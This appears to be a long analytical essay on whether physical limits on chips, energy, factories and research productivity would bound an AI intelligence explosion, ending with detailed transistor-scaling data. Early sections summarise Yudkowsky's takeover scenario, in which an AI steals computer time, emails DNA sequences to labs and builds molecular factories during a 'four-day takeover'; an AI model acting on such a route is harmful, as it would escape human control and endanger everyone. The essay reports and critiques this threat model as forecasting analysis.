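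Two physicists consulted by the funder Open Philanthropy, Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, also saw a large gap between real computation and the Landauer limit. At that limit, a brain that uses 20 watts could erase about 10²² bits per second, but Kaplan said its real rate of computation is almost certainly many orders of magnitude lower. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) describes useful, scalable computers as "not remotely close" to the limit. It also describes closing the gap as an extraordinarily hard engineering problem that brains have probably not solved either.

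### The margin's part in a hard takeoff

In Cannell's account of Yudkowsky's argument, a human-level AI rewrites its own code, becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient than a brain, and soon develops nanotechnology. Cannell therefore disputes the premise that brains are inefficient.

Yudkowsky gives hardware improvement a smaller role, and in the 2008 debate he called it "in some ways the least interesting factor" in a takeoff. He stressed that an AI could spread to more machines, perhaps onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas the brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he no longer expects Moore's law to matter much, because he thinks chip factories take so long to build that an AI would first improve its algorithms and buy or steal time on existing computers.

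New hardware comes at the end of his scenario. Once the AI has used up the quick gains, it works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. It uses those proteins to build molecular factories, which make much faster processors. A margin of six orders of magnitude would make that last step very valuable, but the takeoff is well under way by then, so a margin of only one order of magnitude would weaken the last step without affecting the earlier ones.

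### Whether there is a way to get there

The main objection to this view is that a design can obey every law of physics and still be impossible to build. Making atomically precise parts may require tools that already contain such parts, and there may be no series of workable intermediate machines that leads from today's tools to those.

Hanson makes a milder version of the objection. He agrees that physics allows full nanotechnology and that the ultimate limits on production lie many orders of magnitude beyond present capacities, but he disputes the timing. A study of what physical law permits gives little indication of how quickly anyone will get there, and he finds no argument in Drexler's work for a sudden arrival, beyond the fact that finished nanotechnology could do many things quickly. He points out that jet planes can circle the world in a day or two, but the first country to industrialise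 could not use them to conquer it.

In 2013 Hanson guessed that the field had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, and that one to three centuries remained. At a constant pace, his percentages imply roughly 60 to 240 more years. He asked experts for better estimates.

Other critics doubt the designs. Drexler's best-known designs are for machines with stiff, diamond-like parts. The physicist Richard Jones argues that this style of engineering suits large machines but not molecular ones, because heat constantly shakes molecular parts and the surface of a very small diamond can rearrange itself into graphite. Living cells use flexible molecules that exploit the shaking, and Jones expects more progress from imitating cells. He adds that machines that work only in a cold vacuum would have almost no economic value.

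Drexler's defenders can answer some of these objections. Adamantane, a ten-carbon fragment of the diamond lattice with hydrogen atoms on its surface, survives melting at 270 °C without turning into graphite. Scanning probe microscopes can position single atoms at room temperature. A factory could build products in a vacuum that work outside it, and chipmakers already carry out many steps in vacuum chambers. But stable fragments and slow, atom-by-atom placement fall far short of a machine that builds other machines quickly and without errors.

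The best evidence for a route comes from biology. Yudkowsky pointed out to Hanson that the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, is already a fairly general molecular factory, and that ribosomes can make more ribosomes. Drexler's first paper on the subject proposed protein engineering as the starting point. Soft machines might therefore build the first hard ones, in which case Jones's preferred approach would be a step on Drexler's path. However, ribosomes show only that molecular factories can exist in water, and cells do not build diamond-like machinery. Cannell also argues that cells already copy DNA and rearrange matter using close to the minimum energy, so artificial replicators could not use much less. If he is right, that limits the energy savings in manufacturing, but not necessarily the speed of a computer made that way.

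The usual reply to Hanson's estimate is that it assumes human researchers. A reader of his critique accepted that human researchers would need a century or two but expected machine intelligence to shorten the wait. Hanson's side of the 2008 debate lends this some support. He doubted that manufacturing could be fully automated without full AI, since manufacturers depend on skilled people for work they do not know how to automate. A superintelligent system would remove that obstacle. Hanson still found it extreme to suppose that a week-old AI could turn a few mail-order proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

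Yudkowsky's 2013 version of this view relies on his belief that molecular nanotechnology was liable to follow very soon if pure reasoning could predict protein structures. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020, and no molecular factory of the kind he described has followed. This is only a partial test, because his scenario also included a superintelligent designer to use the predictions, but it does show that knowing how proteins fold is a smaller part of the task than he suggested.

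The remaining steps include experiments, which faster thinking does not always speed up. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks so fast that, during a four-day takeover, it spends what feels like twenty thousand years waiting for its proteins to arrive. He argues that most laboratories are limited by their researchers, since the laboratories close at night, whereas particle physicists and astronomers use every available minute on their instruments. But he allows that the time needed to build new sensors and tools could hold back a takeoff over short periods.

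## The view that device limits do not set the bound

Cannell and Drexler disagree about how much better a single device can get, but other writers doubt that device limits determine how far AI can go. Some expect total computing power to keep growing after chips stop improving, because people or robots can build more chips and run better software on them. Others expect progress to slow long before chips reach a physical limit, because research gets harder and factories take years to build. Both views can be right, since the first is about how far computing can grow and the second is about how fast.

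### Forethought's budget

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the room for growth without regulation and other human obstacles. It measures growth in effective compute, the number of operations available, adjusted for how efficiently software uses them. A training method that gets the same result from half the operations doubles effective compute, just as twice as many chips would. Gains from different sources multiply, so their orders of magnitude add.

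| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chips | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, using the sun's whole output | 9 more | 32 |

The estimate that better chips could improve energy efficiency by six orders of magnitude comes from comparing present chips with the Landauer limit. Forethought expects CMOS to deliver only about two of those six orders.

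The hardware part of the budget is the power available to chips multiplied by the operations they perform per joule. Switching speed, feature size and material strength do not appear in the budget, so a limit on any of them matters here only if it affects the energy per operation. For example, ten slow chips do as many operations per second as one chip that runs ten times faster, and they draw the same power if each operation takes the same energy.

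Slow chips take longer on any calculation whose steps must run in order, and adding more chips does not speed up those steps. Slow chips are better suited to running many AI systems at once. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, point out that more computing lets the same software run in more copies, which is like hiring more researchers.

The estimate for chip production starts from electricity. Data centres use 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's supply, and AI accounts for 10 to 20 percent of that, so AI chips use roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent. Solar power on Earth could also multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000. The two factors together give

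100 × 3,000 = 300,000,

or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5. Capturing all of the sun's light in space would add another factor of a billion.

The factor of 3,000 looks high. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* (2026) estimates that solar panels on all of the world's land would supply 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 330 times present consumption. They would also need 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, more than three times the known resources. If the factor is 330 instead, chip production could grow about 33,000-fold, or 4.5 orders of magnitude. This lowers the total of 23 orders of magnitude by only about one.

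### How soft the software figure is

The largest of these estimated gains is also the least certain. Forethought estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and assumed in early 2025 that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, the model's learning efficiency could improve by five orders of magnitude before it matched the brain's.

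Forethought then adds four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain itself, because people spend little of their lives in concentrated study, the material they learn from could be much better, and evolution had to build brains under biological constraints. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

None of these steps relies on a physical limit. The first five orders of magnitude depend on the assumed size of one training run, and would fall to three if a model matched people after 10²⁷ operations. The other four to ten are a judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be. The top of the full range is a million times the bottom. Davidson and colleagues attach "very wide uncertainty" to the estimate, and they give 13 orders in their summary but 12 in the body. However, the estimate covers only training efficiency and leaves out other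 software gains, such as better use of a model after training.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, as did going from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, the six orders of magnitude from better chips would allow two such jumps, and the 23 available on Earth would allow nearly eight, rather than making an AI 10²³ times more capable.

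### Unused capacity and falling costs

Some of the room for growth is in chips that already exist. Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU programs at the cloud company Together AI, has written a case against a hardware wall, which the company's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. Large training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach only about 20 percent of their chips' peak arithmetic speed. The figure is often below 10 percent when models answer users' queries.

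Meta's figure for its largest Llama 4 model, quoted by Nesov, supports this. Each GPU averaged 390 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, about a fifth of an H100's peak for that format. The H100's peak for 16-bit numbers is half as high, so the same speed would be about two-fifths of it. Part of the unused capacity therefore appeared when chipmakers added faster formats that software could not yet fully use. This also helps explain why Asterisk's figures for the share of capacity in use, 30 to 75 percent, are higher than Fu's.

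Perfect use of the chips would speed up training about fivefold and could speed up answering queries more than tenfold. No real system would get that far, since chips have to wait for data from memory and from one another. Fu expects roughly the next tenfold improvement to come from training with 4-bit numbers and from co-design, which means fitting the model, its software and the chip to each other. Nvidia made a start toward this in the latest MLPerf round, with gains of 20 to 85 percent from software alone.

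The chip analyst Dylan Patel goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, arguing that co-design can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take nearly seven doublings, none of which could undo another. Co-design also has a drawback. In Patel's own example, DeepSeek shaped parts of its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the model now runs poorly on Google's TPUs.

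Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. The models in use in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs was not yet visible. His two arguments are compatible with Dettmers's claim that GPUs have run out of one-off features, but they weaken the conclusion that AI must therefore stall, at least for another order of magnitude or so.

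Chips can also keep getting cheaper after physical limits stop their performance from improving. At present, a factory has to recover much of its cost before the next generation makes its equipment outdated. If chips stopped improving, it could produce the same design for decades while its engineers kept learning how to reduce waste. Competition could also lower prices, since Nvidia's gross margin is about three-quarters of its revenue. Cheaper production would not reduce the electricity each operation uses, so energy efficiency would eventually limit how far the cost of computing could fall.

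### Diminishing returns to research

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may reach human level. He rejects the claim that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks a claim of such unusual growth needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have given, though he does not call the growth physically impossible.

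Thorstad's main argument is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, just as fishing gets harder in a pond that nobody restocks. For example, drug companies won more than forty approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He thinks that research on AI and its hardware will also become less productive.

Moore's law is his best example. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because the industry kept adding researchers. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that the productivity of semiconductor research falls by about 6.8 percent a year, which halves it roughly every ten years.

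The same history can look like a success. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a response to an early version of the study, objects that chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s. On this view, it is hardly surprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first.

The returns were large. By a rough calculation, each doubling of the research workforce went with about five doublings of density. Thorstad dates the eighteenfold drop in productivity to 1971 to 2014. Assuming one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21 times in that period, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. Davidson and colleagues use a similar figure, about five doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research.

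If better chips supply the labour for the next round of research, progress speeds up when doubling research effort more than doubles the computing it produces. Five doublings of computing for each doubling of effort is far above that threshold. Davidson and colleagues expect the real number to be lower, because the historical inputs included equipment as well as thinking and because returns should shrink near physical limits. They still give about a 65 percent chance that improvements in chip technology alone could sustain accelerating progress, and about 75 percent for chips and software together.

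If the historical ratio held, a sixteenfold increase in research effort would be enough to achieve all six orders of magnitude of possible improvement in chips. Six orders are about 20 doublings, which would take four doublings of effort. But the ratio comes from decades of refining one technology, CMOS, and four of the six orders lie beyond it, where nobody knows what the returns will be.

Thorstad also doubts that more computing power brings a proportional gain in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks, in which performance improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially. Davidson and colleagues already allow for something like this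 by counting a thousandfold increase as a single jump in ability. The disagreement is about whether eight such jumps would count as an explosion, which depends on how quickly they came. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to philosophical critics of the singularity hypothesis, argues that even a weak version of it is nearly as worrying for AI safety as a strong one.

### The time it takes to build factories

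Thorstad argues that bottlenecks would limit progress even if research did not get harder. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. For hardware, he expects the slow part to include mining, generating power, and building factories and their equipment. A new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars.

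Delays differ greatly between software and hardware. According to Davidson and colleagues, training a leading model takes about three months. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but they estimate that printing as many chips as the world already has would take about a year. Building new factories takes years. A new generation of printing machines takes even longer to have an effect, because the supplier must first build the machines and chipmakers must install them.

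Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* looks at what happens when robots can build factories and more robots. US manufacturing produces about half the value of its buildings and machines each year, so at best it could double them in about two years. Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten this to about a year. Much faster growth would be difficult at first because an ordinary factory takes one to two years to build. Doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks, at a very high cost.

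The 300,000-fold increase in the budget is about 18 doublings, which would take 18 years at one doubling a year. Forethought expects the growth rate itself to double after every one to five doublings, as robots become easier to make. If the rate doubled after every three doublings, the same growth would take about six years, and the first three doublings would take half of that time. Even if this reasoning is right, factories would add little in the first year or two.

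Chip factories may also be slower to copy than most factories. Binder calculates that a solar grid designed for rapid construction could double in weeks if robots did all the work, so energy need not hold growth back. He warns that chips need much longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing than panels and cables do, so chip production could be a tighter constraint than energy.

### What AI has done for chip design

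AI systems now do a substantial part of chip design, so we can see which of these obstacles they have reduced. Among finished chips, the best example is Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with Broadcom to run AI models. Human engineers chose its architecture, and AI helped design, check and improve the circuits that implement it.

Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that AI improved on human designs by 56 percent for a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, 21 percent for one that combines 4-bit numbers, and 10 percent for one that adds up 32-bit totals. The gains were smaller for the larger units that contain such circuits. Matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers, became 10 percent smaller, and the units that apply one instruction to many numbers became 8 percent smaller. A 10 percent saving makes room for about 11 percent more units in the same area.

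Other projects gave AI more of the design work. At the startup Architect Labs, two people wrote the specification for an AI chip called Redwood, and the company's AI system produced and checked the logic in under two weeks. The company projects that Redwood will deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices. So far Redwood exists only on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to implement different designs.

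*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that turned a 219-word specification into a complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The processor ran at 1.48 GHz and was about as fast as a low-end Intel Celeron from 2011. Kundu, in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, notes that the processor was simulated, using an academic model of a 7 nm process. The achievement was how quickly and independently the agent worked, since the processor was far behind what people can design for such a process.

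By November 2026, AI agents were also producing new processor architectures. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that a processor called Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a comparison core in tests before manufacture, and 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned. The comparison core was a simple one that carries out instructions in order, so the result does not mean that Frostbite is four times as efficient as the best existing processors.

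All of these gains came from better design of logic and layout, which got more out of a given manufacturing process. None of the projects made transistors smaller or found a new kind of switch. *QiMeng (2025)*, a research programme on automated processor design, describes its goal as better performance "under identical fabrication technology". Such gains can continue only until a design makes full use of the process.

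AI is also cutting the time to design a chip from 18–24 months to less than a year, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. The Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the final layout goes to the factory. The industry spends more than $80 billion a year on design labour, and about 53 percent of semiconductor companies have trouble finding engineers who know the advanced tools, so extra AI workers would be useful immediately.

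Manufacturing is only beginning to change in the same way. The software company Synopsys plans to release agents that simulate manufacturing processes and prepare masks, the stencils for printing circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. These agents could reduce the number of trial runs a factory needs, but they do not replace the factory.

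### Whether AI researchers would remove the slowdown

If each improvement takes more researchers than the last, as Bloom and colleagues argue, an AI that can copy itself can supply them. Thorstad replies that the depletion of good ideas is "a feature of problems, not agents", so AI researchers would face it too. He is right that they would not make good ideas more plentiful, but the number of ideas found also depends on how many researchers are looking.

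Suppose AI had to fit ten years of Moore's law into one. That would take ten times the present research effort at the start of the year. At the historical rate of decline, research productivity halves over ten years' worth of progress, so by the end of the year it would take twenty times the present effort. This is a small increase for software that can run in thousands of copies, even if duplicated work wasted most of their effort. Diminishing returns of this size would not stop an AI workforce from greatly speeding up chip research.

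Production is a bottleneck that faster chip design can't remove. If a chip takes 20 months to design and another 12 months to produce in large numbers, cutting the design time to nine months shortens the total from 32 months to 21. Even instant design would leave the 12 months of production, so the whole cycle could become at most 2.7 times faster. Companies can overlap the two stages to some extent, but extra designers would do little to speed up production.

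Greater intelligence might speed up only some of the experiments that hardware research requires. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) argues that some physical steps cannot be hurried, but others may seem unavoidable only because nobody has thought of a way around them. For example, instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, an AI might learn the same thing from small, quick experiments. Loosemore admits that nobody can know in advance which steps can be avoided.

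The case for slow progress is therefore strongest for factories and new manufacturing methods, and weakest for chip design. It also applies more to the early stages than to the end. Davidson and colleagues find it fairly plausible that growth would start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, because of delays in making chips, and later become extremely fast, because physical limits are so far away. In another of their scenarios, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then stalls, so further progress has to wait for hardware.

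Choosing between these scenarios would require estimating how long particular technologies would take to develop with a given number of AI workers. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that almost nobody has tried to do this. It names only one public example, Binder's work on solar power, which does not cover chip manufacturing.

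## How much smaller parts can get

The "2 nm" in a process name is only a label. The transistors and wires on the newest chips are many times larger, so any estimate of how much further they can shrink has to start from their real sizes. Starting from 2 nm would understate the room left, because a part that wide is only about eight silicon atoms across and three halvings would reduce it to a single atom.

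### Process names and real dimensions

The density of a chip depends mainly on the distances between repeated parts, which engineers call pitches. The gate pitch is the distance from the middle of one gate to the middle of the next, and the minimum wire pitch is measured the same way between the narrowest wires. Intel's 18A process, whose name stands for 18 ångströms or 1.8 nm, has a gate pitch of 50 nm and a minimum wire pitch of 32 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025). The gate pitch has not changed since Intel 4, two processes earlier. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) gives an unofficial gate pitch of 45 nm for N2, the "2 nm" process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

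Gate length is less certain. *Fundamental constraints for the length of the MOSFET conduction channel* (2020) puts the channel length at about 10 nm. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020), part of an industry roadmap published by the engineering association IEEE, projected that gate length would settle at around 12 nm. The table uses 12 nm for gate length and 0.24 nm for one silicon atom.

| Dimension | Size | Width in silicon atoms |
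|---|---|---|
| Gate length | about 12 nm | 50 |
| Wire pitch (18A) | 32–36 nm | 130–150 |
| Gate pitch (N2, 18A) | 45–50 nm | 190–210 |
| Height of a row of logic (N2, 18A) | 138–160 nm | 580–670 |

A process whose name implies smaller features can have more widely spaced wires. A teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, found a wire pitch of 32.5 nm in a Chinese "7 nm" chip and 36 nm in an Intel 18A chip. Intel could use wider spacing because it had moved the power wiring to the back of the chip, leaving more room for signal wires on the front. The Intel chip still fits far more transistors into each square millimetre.

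Designers arrange logic in rows of small standard blocks. According to Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, density depends on a unit of area equal to the gate pitch times the row height. For the most compact 18A blocks, this is 50 nm × 160 nm = 8,000 nm². One gate normally crosses two transistors, one of each CMOS type, so the maximum density is 250 million transistors per square millimetre. Real designs fall below this because they have to leave some columns empty to separate neighbouring blocks.

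Analysts disagree about the resulting densities. TechInsights estimates 313 million transistors per square millimetre for N2 and 238 million for 18A, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. TrendForce reports 236 million for N2, and SemiAnalysis's teardown implies about 183 million for 18A. In both cases the higher estimate is about 1.3 times the lower, so the analysts probably count transistors differently. All these figures are for the most compact logic, and real processors also contain larger and faster blocks.

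At 313 million transistors per square millimetre, each transistor takes up about 3,200 nm², the area of a square 57 nm on a side. At 236 million, each takes up about 4,200 nm², the area of a square 65 nm on a side. Both squares are more than 200 atoms wide.

Transistor density has also risen much more slowly than the process names imply. If the names were real widths, going from TSMC's "6 nm" process to its "2 nm" process would have multiplied density by nine. The actual increase was between two and three times, starting from SemiAnalysis's figure of 107.7 million transistors per square millimetre for the older process.

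This matters for forecasts that treat process names as measurements. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* assumed that transistors would stop shrinking somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nm, and used process names as a stand-in for transistor size because they had closely tracked a transistor's smallest dimension in the past. It predicted that GPUs of the present kind would stop improving between 2027 and 2035. By that measure, a 2 nm process is already within a factor of three of the limit. The smallest dimension may be that close to its limit, but the spacing between transistors is not, and spacing determines how many fit on a chip.

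### Why shrinking stops before single atoms

**Tunnelling.** A transistor that is switched off holds back electrons with an energy barrier in its channel. Quantum mechanics allows an electron to pass through a barrier that it doesn't have the energy to climb over, which physicists call tunnelling. For a barrier of constant height, the probability is roughly

T ≈ exp(−2L√(2mφ)/ħ),

where L is the width of the barrier, φ is its height above the electron's energy, and m is the electron's effective mass, a measure of how heavy it seems to be as it moves through the crystal. Because L is in the exponent, shortening the barrier by a fixed amount multiplies the leakage by a fixed factor. With an effective mass of 0.19 electron masses, a typical value for silicon, and a barrier of 0.3 eV, each nanometre removed multiplies tunnelling by about twelve.

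| Width of barrier | Probability of tunnelling |
|---|---|
| 12 nm | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 8 nm | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 nm | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 nm | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 nm | 0.09 |

Heat also gives some electrons enough energy to get over the barrier. At room temperature the fraction is about exp(−φ/kT), or 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the same barrier. Tunnelling exceeds this thermal leakage when the barrier is slightly less than 5 nm wide. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review of carbon nanotube transistors, likewise reports that electrons start to tunnel directly from source to drain (the terminals at the ends of the channel) once the channel is shorter than 5 nm.

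Other estimates differ, partly because some circuits tolerate more leakage than others. Mehrotra, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Engineering Nanowire n-MOSFETs at Lg < 8 nm*, found that tunnelling becomes a major limit on performance below 8 nm. *Nanoscale Field-Effect Transistors* puts the limit at about 4 nm for the transistors in conventional main memory, which have to pass hundreds of millions of times more current when on than when off. *Fundamental constraints for the length of the MOSFET conduction channel* shows that a much lower published figure, 1.2 nm, is too optimistic, because the drain voltage narrows the barrier and electrons tunnel through a distance much shorter than the channel.

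According to the formula, doubling the effective mass of the electrons allows a barrier about 30 percent thinner with the same leakage. Mehrotra and colleagues simulated transistors in which strain or a different crystal orientation made the electrons behave as if they were heavier, and found that this could increase the current a very short transistor carries when on. Engineers like some materials for their speed because the electrons in them are light and accelerate easily, but according to IRDS, light electrons also tunnel more.

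Production chips also keep their channels well above 5 nm because the gate's control over the channel weakens as the channel gets shorter. The drain's electric field reaches into the channel. Once the channel is about as short as the distance over which that field dies away, the drain has more influence than the gate, and the transistor no longer turns off properly. This weakening control is why IRDS expected channels to stop shrinking at around 12 nm.

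Engineers can delay the problem by making the channel thinner and putting the gate on more sides of it. Older transistors had a gate on top, later ones had a gate on three sides of an upright fin, and N2 and 18A have a gate that wraps around thin horizontal sheets of silicon. *Intel Presents the Final Frontier of Transistor Architecture at IEDM* (Gianfagna, 2024) describes an experimental Intel transistor of this type with a gate 6 nm long and a channel 3 nm thick, or about 12 atoms. Lammers, a writer for Semiconductor Digest, reports that the Intel team found electrons moved less easily in thinner channels because they scattered off the surfaces. Silicon gates can probably shrink to about half their present length, but Intel's device is already close to the range where tunnelling dominates.

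**Variation.** Manufacturers adjust the electrical behaviour of silicon by adding small numbers of foreign atoms, called dopants. In a channel 12 nm long, 10 nm wide and 5 nm thick, a common concentration of 10¹⁸ dopants per cubic centimetre gives an average of 0.6 atoms per transistor. If the atoms land at random, more than half the transistors get none, about a third get one, and the rest get two or more, so they would switch at different voltages. *A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor* (2014) notes that designers responded by leaving the channel undoped in transistors with gates shorter than 100 nm.

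Removing the dopants doesn't make transistors identical. One missing layer of atoms makes a 3 nm channel about 8 percent thinner, and gate edges are rough at the same scale. Chips need almost every transistor to work. If one in a billion is faulty, a chip with 100 billion transistors has 100 faults. Drexler's atomically precise manufacturing would solve this problem if it became possible, but it would not stop electrons from tunnelling.

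**Wires.** Smaller transistors need narrower wires, and a wire's resistance is inversely proportional to its cross-section. Halving both the width and the height therefore quadruples the resistance per micrometre. The resistance of copper wires rises even faster because they need a lining to stop copper atoms from escaping into the chip, and the lining cannot shrink in proportion. For example, a square wire 16 nm on a side with a 2 nm lining on its sides and bottom has room for copper measuring 12 by 14 nm. If the wire shrinks to 8 nm and the lining stays the same thickness, the copper measures 4 by 6 nm and has seven times the resistance per micrometre.

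Electrons in a wire this narrow also collide with its surfaces and with the boundaries between copper crystals, which raises the resistance further. According to IRDS, the resistance of the smallest wires has begun to increase exponentially. Strong currents can also push atoms out of place in thin wires, and the insulation between wires breaks down if it is too thin.

Chipmakers have some ways around this. Moving the power supply to the back of the chip let Intel widen its signal wires and increase density by 8 to 10 percent. Intel (2026) has also made experimental ruthenium wires with air gaps between them. These had up to 35 percent less capacitance (the charge a wire must take on to change voltage) and allowed higher frequencies than copper. Such changes postpone the problem, since ruthenium wires also gain resistance as they get narrower.

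### Memory on the chip

A processor keeps the data it needs most often in SRAM, a fast memory built from the same kind of transistors as its logic. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them form a loop of two switches that keep each other in the same state, and the other two connect the loop to the wires that read and write the bit.

SRAM cells shrank more slowly than logic and for a while stopped shrinking. The compact SRAM cell in TSMC's N3E process measures 0.021 square micrometres, the same as in N5, the generation before, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. IRDS attributes the slowdown to the growing difficulty of reducing the gate pitch and the spacing of the fins. Logic designers could partly make up for this by using fewer fins in each transistor and rearranging the contacts. The most compact SRAM cells already used very few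 fins, so there were fewer to remove.

Variation affects SRAM more than most logic. The two halves of the loop have to be well matched, or the cell may lose its bit when the processor reads it. Smaller transistors differ more from one another, and a large chip has so many cells that even rare mismatches matter.

N2 shrank the SRAM cell to about 0.0175 square micrometres, 17 percent smaller than in N3E, mainly because its wrap-around gates control the channel better. In *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, Schilling (2026) reports a larger improvement for A14, TSMC's next full generation, with SRAM density rising 28 percent to about 48 million bits per square millimetre, after increases of 6 and 11 percent in earlier steps. The standstill between N5 and N3E was therefore due to a limit of fin-shaped transistors, and a new transistor design let the cell shrink again. Even so, the cell shrank by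 only a sixth over the three generations from N5 to N2.

### Very small transistors in the laboratory

Researchers have made transistors with parts far smaller than those in any product. In 2012, a team led by Michelle Simmons at the University of New South Wales built a transistor whose active part was a single phosphorus atom in silicon. They used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to remove hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, which let them place the phosphorus to within one position in the crystal. Electrons passed through the atom one at a time, and nearby electrodes controlled the flow. The device worked only at temperatures close to absolute zero, because at room temperature heat would swamp the small energy differences it relied on.

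Two later devices worked at room temperature. Sujay Desai, Ali Javey and colleagues at Berkeley reported one of them, a transistor with a 1 nm gate, in 2016. The gate was a single carbon nanotube, and the channel was molybdenum disulfide, a material that forms sheets three atoms thick. Electrons in this material are heavier than in silicon, so they tunnel less. The transistor passed about a million times more current when on than when off.

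In 2022, Tian-Ling Ren's group at Tsinghua University used the edge of a graphene sheet as the gate, so the gate was only 0.34 nm long, the thickness of one layer of carbon atoms. The channel was again molybdenum disulfide, and the current when the transistor was on was up to about 100,000 times the current when it was off.

Neither device shows that a 1 nm barrier can hold back electrons, because the electric field of a tiny gate spreads beyond the gate and blocks a longer stretch of the channel. In simulations, the blocked stretch was about 4 nm long in the 2016 transistor and 4.5 nm in the 2022 one. These lengths are several times those of the gates and close to the length at which tunnelling becomes a serious problem in silicon.

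Shrinking the gate alone also does little for density. IRDS expected the gate pitch to stop at about 38 nm, with 12 nm for the channel, about 14 nm for the metal contact to the source or drain, and 12 nm for insulation on either side of the gate. If the channel shrank twelvefold to 1 nm and everything else stayed the same, the pitch would fall to 27 nm and density would rise by only 40 percent. The contacts cannot shrink much because smaller contacts have more resistance.

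More recently, the big chipmakers have concentrated on fitting whole circuits into less space. CMOS normally places its two types of transistor side by side, but a CFET (complementary field-effect transistor) stacks one on top of the other. Intel announced in June 2026 that it had built an inverter, the simplest CMOS circuit, from stacked transistors with a gate pitch of 45 nm. TSMC had demonstrated one at 48 nm in 2024, according to Lammers. Ohara (2026), in *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露!*, reports that TSMC has since made the smallest working six-transistor SRAM cell using the same approach. These gate pitches are no smaller than those of current products, so the saving in area comes entirely from stacking.

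### The roadmap to 2029 and beyond

N2 went into volume production in the last quarter of 2025. Jacobs, in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*, gives its density as about 15 percent higher than N3E's for a typical mixture of circuits and up to 20 percent higher for logic alone. TSMC's published plans continue at a similar pace:

| Process | Planned production | Change in density or area |
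|---|---|---|
| N2U | 2028 | 2–3% denser than N2P, an improved version of N2 |
| A14 | 2028 | logic more than 20% denser than N2 |
| A13 | 2029 | 6% less area than A14 |

TSMC (2025) promised that A14 would increase logic density by more than 20 percent, and Ohara gives a more recent figure of 23 percent. The process was on schedule in July 2026, with trial production due in 2027, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*. A13 is the same design made 3 percent smaller in each direction, which reduces its area by 6 percent. TSMC (2026) plans to follow in 2029 with A12, a version of A14 that delivers power from the back of the chip.

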